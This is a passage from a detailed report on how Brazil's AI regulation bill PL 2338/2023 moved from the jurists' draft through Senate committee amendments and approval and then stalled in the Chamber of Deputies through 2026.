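The Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), Brazil's federal audit court, examined PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023, but not the jurists' draft itself (TCU, 2024). According to its *Primeira etapa do acompanhamento da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, the audit aimed to identify risks that regulation posed to the national AI strategy. In an infographic, TCU warned that legislation could create barriers to Brazil's social and economic development, and listed dependence on imported technology among the risks. These were possible effects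 of legislating on AI, so they do not by themselves favour the Chamber's bill over the jurists' text.

### Policing, racism and the missing subjects

Civil society's main objection was that the draft permitted too much. Azevedo and colleagues wanted to ban live and retrospective biometric identification in policing, predictive policing, emotion recognition and lethal autonomous weapons. They argued that classifying predictive policing as high-risk gave it legal approval, and that it would automate racist practices in a country that already imprisons Black people on a mass scale.

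On facial recognition, they cited wrongful arrests in Brazil and a police trial of the technology in Wales, in which more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts concerned innocent people. They also found a contradiction in the article on live identification, which requires a judge's authorisation even for crimes in progress, although Brazilian law allows arrests without a warrant in those cases.

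The jurists wrote that many submissions had warned of the danger, and that they had therefore made live identification depend on a specific law. That law would have to guard against discrimination and require an official to check each match before acting on it. The check could prevent some wrongful arrests, but the objection to surveillance would remain, because the cameras would still scan everyone who passed.

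The draft also says little about jobs and the environment, which Maranhão thought belonged in the national AI strategy. Its high-risk list does cover AI used for hiring, dismissal, assigning tasks and monitoring staff, but the draft offers nothing to workers whose jobs AI replaces.

The draft includes a general principle on the environment and a duty to report incidents that cause serious environmental damage. It does not require companies to disclose how much energy or water their systems consume. Azevedo and colleagues wanted the bill to require this, and cited a planned Google data centre in Uruguay that could use up to 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, as much as 55,000 people use.

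## From the draft to PL 2338/2023 and through Viana's committee

The Senate had ordered the jurists' draft as a substitute for three pending bills, but Pacheco filed it as a new bill under his own name. The Senate's procedural record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, dates the filing to 3 May 2023, five months after the jurists delivered their report.

Gomes wrote that the new bill had used the draft "em grande medida" (to a large extent). Both texts have 45 articles and a one-year wait before they take effect. The filed bill has nine chapters, covering definitions, rights, risk classes, governance, liability, codes of practice, incident reports, supervision and final provisions. Some article numbers also match, with discrimination in article 12 and liability in article 27 of both texts.

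Pacheco's written justification repeats the two aims in the jurists' covering statement: rights for people whom AI already affects, and legal certainty for innovators.

### Which house gets the last word

PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber, so under article 65 of the Constitution any Senate amendments would have gone back there. If the Senate had put the jurists' text into that bill as an amendment, deputies could have rejected it and sent their original ten articles to the president for signature.

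Because PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, senators decide whether to accept any changes the Chamber makes to it.

The new route also had disadvantages for the Senate. An amended PL 21/2020 would have needed only one more vote in the Chamber, where deputies could have accepted or refused the Senate's changes but not written new ones. Deputies can rewrite all of PL 2338/2023, and if they do, the bill needs another vote in the Senate. The Chamber can also reject the bill outright, which would end its passage through Congress.

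### Viana's agenda and Gomes's text

Pacheco also proposed the committee that would examine the bill. The Senate created the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA) on 15 August 2023 to study the bills connected with the jurists' report and any new ones on the subject. A day later, the Senate's leadership joined PL 2338/2023 to PL 21/2020 and four other bills so that a single opinion would cover them all.

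Carlos Viana, a senator from Minas Gerais, chaired the committee and controlled its agenda. A committee agenda published by the Senado Federal lists 13 full members and 13 alternates, with Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, as vice-chair. Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur on 23 August and decided which wording and amendments to recommend.

At the committee's first hearing, on 17 October 2023, Mendes, Mota Alves, Sombra, Maranhão and Bioni presented the jurists' report. Wimmer and Aranha spoke at later hearings for the data protection authority and the Ministry of Justice, so at least seven of the commission's eighteen members took part. Other hearings covered universities, health, regulation abroad, elections, cybercrime and the effects on particular industries. The jurists' commission had no Indigenous members, but Time'i Awaete, of the Assurini people of the Xingu, spoke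 at the committee's hearing on competitiveness and jobs.

Gomes counted 83 speakers in 14 sessions between 17 October and 1 November, but Senado Federal lists only ten hearings in those weeks. The last was the committee's fourteenth meeting, which may explain the difference.

A second round of hearings in mid-2024 included groups that had been missing in 2022. A lawyer for the trade union federation CUT spoke on 2 July, alongside Reporters Without Borders and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. The next day, the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat and an association of dubbing artists appeared alongside Google and the banking federation Febraban. Business was more prominent at the other two hearings. The software association ABES and the industry confederation CNI were among the speakers at the 1 July hearing on risk classes, and CNI returned on 4 September for a hearing on self-regulation.

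Gomes used his opinion to answer critics of how the Senate handled written contributions. He wrote that the committee had received thousands, but that Congress does not publish them as a public consultation would. Congress analyses them, and elected members then decide. He was open to a debate about more transparency but thought that debate belonged elsewhere.

### Viana's amendments and Pontes's rival bill

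Viana's first two amendments to the jurists' scheme, numbers 2 and 3, date from 12 December 2023.

Amendment 2 would have deleted the authority's power to update the risk list. Companies would have gained certainty, but Congress would have had to pass a new law each time a dangerous use appeared that the jurists had not foreseen, a serious drawback in a field that changes so fast. Gomes rejected the amendment in his first opinion, on 7 June 2024.

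Amendment 3 would have taken credit scoring off the high-risk list and limited the entry on biometric identification to use by the state. Banks would have avoided the heavier duties for their scoring systems, as would shops that used facial recognition on their customers. Gomes accepted the amendment in part. The list the Senate eventually approved has no separate entry for credit scoring, so Viana seems to have obtained that change.

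Amendment 35, filed on 12 June 2024, would have shortened the definition of discrimination. Gomes accepted it in full within a week. The jurists had taken their definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which binds Brazil regardless of the bill's wording, so the practical effect may be small.

Viana filed three more amendments, all of which the committee rejected, according to Senado Federal's record. Being chair evidently gave him no special control over the text. Of his six amendments, the committee accepted one in full and one in part, while Alessandro Vieira, an alternate member, had eight of 18 accepted in full and five in part.

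Pontes went further than Viana, proposing on 28 November 2023 to replace the whole bill with a text of 22 articles, about half the length of Pacheco's. Gomes accepted it in part, taking some of its content into a substitute that kept the overall structure of Pacheco's bill. Of 14 further amendments from Pontes, the committee accepted one in full and five in part. He missed the final committee vote on an authorised absence, according to the minutes published by the Senado Federal.

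### The postponement of July 2024

Viana had the most influence over timing. The committee had scheduled the bill for 12 June 2024, but that meeting did not take place. On 18 June Gomes presented a revised opinion, and senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton asked for time to study it. After the three July hearings, Gomes read another version on 4 July, and the committee planned to vote on 9 July.

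The committee did not vote. The news outlet Brasil de Fato attributed the postponement to a decision by Viana. The Senate's procedural record includes no reason for the delay, but it shows that Marcos Rogério, a senator from Rondônia, asked the same day to postpone both the debate and the vote. It also shows that twelve new amendments arrived on 8 and 9 July. Gomes had not yet given an opinion on them.

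In a debate transcribed by Senado Federal, a speaker argued against waiting. The speaker said that the text had already gone through two years of analysis and hearings, and that it was being treated as a priority rather than rushed. The speaker added that the process was only beginning, since the Chamber would still consider the bill. Another complaint was that people were confusing the bill with a separate one on fake news.

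The delay lasted almost five months, during which the committee held only one more hearing, the September session on self-regulation. Viana's decision was probably not the only cause. Gomes had also been on leave for nearly five months, according to another Senado Federal transcript, in which the chair welcomed him back when the committee took up the bill again.

Gomes read a new version on 28 November. He said it balanced fundamental rights with the conditions for technological development. In a note, SEESP, the engineers' union in São Paulo, described improvements to the bill's provisions on workers' rights, risk and innovation. But a commentary in Brasil de Fato accused the federal government of helping to dismantle a protective bill, only days after President Lula had called for global AI governance at the G20.

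Bargaining was most intense the following week. Senators filed 47 amendments on 2 December alone, and the committee postponed its vote from 3 to 5 December. Gomes accepted 29 amendments in part in the 28 November version and 58 in the 3 December version. The last amendment added to the accepted list, on the day of the vote, came from Marcos Rogério, who had asked for the July delay.

The committee approved the bill on 5 December without a roll call, after an agreement between the parties, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The full Senate approved it on 10 December. Of the 45 amendments filed for the floor debate, Senator Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his own and the other 31 failed, according to Senado Federal's record. The parties also withdrew their requests for separate votes on individual points. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta recorded their opposition.

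### Rights and risk classes in the approved text

The Senate's text keeps the jurists' basic design, with rights for affected people, duties that rise with risk, and a public authority that can impose penalties. It replaces the jurists' roles of supplier and operator with those of developer, distributor and *aplicador* (the organisation that puts a system to use).

Everyone affected by an AI system still has rights to information, privacy and protection from discrimination. The rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review now apply only to high-risk systems, whereas the draft had not limited them by risk class.

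The draft required every supplier to do a preliminary risk assessment. The Senate's text makes this assessment mostly voluntary, although developers of general-purpose and generative AI still have to do one. High-risk systems still need a full algorithmic impact assessment.

The Senate expanded the list of banned uses to include autonomous weapons, systems that help produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that predict from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. The jurists had classed several kinds of crime analysis as high-risk rather than banning them. Civil society groups had asked for bans on predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

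The Senate's text would let police start using live facial recognition in public spaces sooner than the jurists' draft, which would have made them wait for a separate federal law. The Senate's version looks stricter because it is worded as a ban, but it lists exceptions, among them criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, searches for missing people, crimes in progress and the recapture of fugitives.

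Recruitment, education, health care, essential services and the courts remain on the high-risk list. The authority can still add new uses, a power Viana had tried to remove. Before the final vote, Gomes took the algorithms social networks use to recommend and distribute content off the list, as opposition senators had demanded. These algorithms had been added in the Senate and were never on the jurists' list.

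### Liability and the authority

The Senate abandoned the jurists' special liability rules. Consumer cases stay under the Consumer Defence Code, and other cases follow the Civil Code and any special law. A court choosing between fault-based and strict liability must consider how autonomous and risky the system is. If victims are at a disadvantage, or a system's workings make proof too difficult, the judge shifts the burden of proof to the defendant.

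Recruitment is still high-risk under the Senate's text, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's screening software keeps the right to an explanation and to human review. The draft would not have required the applicant to prove fault, but the Senate's text may, unless the judge applies strict liability or reverses the burden of proof.

That result is close to what Sarlet and colleagues had proposed in 2022, because it takes into account how hard it is for the victim to find evidence. It is less predictable, since two courts could choose different rules for similar software. The Senate also did not return to the approach of PL 21/2020, which had made fault the starting point.

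The Senate also filled the gap the jurists had left on supervision by naming the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) to coordinate a new national system. In that system, sector regulators keep authority over their own fields. The highest fine remains R$50 million or 2 per cent of turnover.

### Generative AI and copyright

Unlike the jurists' draft, the Senate's text covers AI-generated content. It requires developers of general-purpose and generative models to document them and look for systemic risks. Synthetic content must carry an identifier that helps people check its origin. In April 2024, Vanderlan Cardoso had proposed an amendment to label audiovisual material made by AI, and Senado Federal records that Gomes accepted it in full.

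PL 21/2020 and the jurists' draft would both have loosened copyright for AI, but the Senate moved toward protecting creators, as the bar association, broadcasters, newspapers and music groups had asked in April 2024. The approved text makes developers disclose which protected works they used. Copyright owners can refuse to let commercial systems use their works, or demand payment. Research institutions, museums, archives and libraries keep a narrower exception.

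### What became of PL 21/2020

The Senate never voted on the merits of the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020. When it passed PL 2338/2023, it declared the Chamber's bill and six others superseded and archived them. Deputies cannot take up the Chamber's text again under its old number, but they can add any part of it to PL 2338/2023.

That possibility is not remote. The Senate sent its bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Luísa Canziani, who wrote the 2021 substitute for PL 21/2020, as chair of the special committee on the new bill. The rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba.

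### The bill in the Chamber

The committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Carneiro and Fernandes's *Informação Técnica* summarises a further seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November. Ribeiro was due to write his report after the hearings ended.

In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full house by the end of the month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the floor agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate.

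The talks were necessary because Pacheco had introduced the bill in the Senate in 2023, which lets senators reject the Chamber's changes. Deputies therefore have good reason to agree on the text with senators before voting.

A week later Ribeiro asked Congress to give priority to a bill with incentives for data centres, but ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill, according to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026). By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, the trade publication Startupi reported. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described his work on the bill during the campaign.

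On 2 December 2026 Motta announced a concentrated effort to vote on pending matters in the three weeks before the recess. The Câmara dos Deputados news agency's *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso* named the budget as a priority and did not mention PL 2338/2023. Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026) added the regulation of large technology companies to the expected business but did not mention the AI bill either.
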